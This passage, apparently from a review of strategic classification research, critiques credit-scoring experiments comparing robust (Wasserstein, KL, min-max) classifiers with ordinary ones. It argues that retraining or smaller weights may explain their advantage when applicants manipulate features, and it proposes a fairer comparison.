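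After deployment, the ordinary classifier was the most accurate when the strength $\zeta$ was 0, and both robust classifiers beat it at every positive $\zeta$. Before deployment, accuracy fell as $\zeta$ rose. In a further test, the Wasserstein method became slightly less accurate as the penalty for moving data rose, which makes the adversary weaker, but it stayed ahead of the ordinary classifier at every penalty level.

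The ambiguity set seems too small to explain these results. The adversary's penalty for moving a data point is at least 30 times the squared distance, so it moves an applicant's features by at most $\|\theta\|/60$ and adds at most $\|\theta\|^2/120$ to the logistic loss. At $\zeta = 80$, applicants move their own features by $80\,\|\theta_S\|$, where $\theta_S$ is the vector of weights on the manipulable features. Even if $\|\theta_S\|$ is only a tenth of $\|\theta\|$, this is at least 480 times as far as the adversary moves them.

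The small radius is defensible, because retraining centres the set on data from applicants who have already adapted. But it suggests that the advantage comes from the retraining. Wang and colleagues describe the robust method as an iterative procedure and do not say whether they also retrained the ordinary classifier. If they trained it only once, its cutoff was out of date as soon as applicants responded, and retraining it might have closed most of the gap.

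The Wasserstein method's accuracy after deployment even rose with the response strength. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier pushing applicants into a more linearly separable arrangement. That cannot be right for the response they simulate, because every applicant moves by the same vector. Any line that separates two groups before the move separates them equally well afterwards if it is shifted by that vector. The rise must come from different weights or a better-placed cutoff.

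### How much the experiments establish together

Four groups compared robust training with a non-robust alternative, and each found that the robust classifier held up better when agents responded strongly. These results are not fully independent, because three of the groups (Maheshwari, Jia and Wang, each with colleagues) used the same public credit dataset, and the fourth, Xue and Sun, also used credit records. The tests all use linear classifiers and agents that respond by formula, with quadratic costs and perfect knowledge of the classifier. In each case, smaller weights or more frequent retraining could account for much of the advantage.

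The response strengths are also hard to compare across papers. They range from $0.05$ to $100$, but agents move by $\zeta\|\theta_S\|$, so a strength of 100 with tiny weights may shift the data less than a strength of 1 with large ones. None of the four groups calibrated the movement to the behavior of real borrowers.

More important, the experimenters chose how the learner's assumptions would be wrong. Maheshwari and colleagues trained a competing method for $\zeta = 0.05$ and then raised $\zeta$, a change that favours smaller weights. Xue and Sun also tested the case where the assumption is right, and the ordinary optimum performed best there. Both tests of response strength change only the size of the response and keep its form fixed. Planning for the largest plausible strength can then work better than using a Wasserstein ball, as in the earlier two-agent example. The credit experiments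 leave out the cases that favour the ball, such as agents who manipulate in unexpected proportions, respond with a delay or misread the rule. The test with a partly identified map comes closest to these cases, because the learner may be wrong about which features agents will change.

Nobody has run the min-max method, the KL method and robust retraining on the same agents with the same information, or compared any of them with the methods that use a set of costs.

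Data for a better test may already exist. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how real people manipulate individual features, though their scoring rule had no ambiguity set. A researcher could train the four classifiers from the table above on such data, add a fifth with an ordinary norm penalty tuned on held-out cases, and measure each one's accuracy after people respond to it. If the fifth did as well as the classifier with both layers, the learner could avoid solving the min-max problem.
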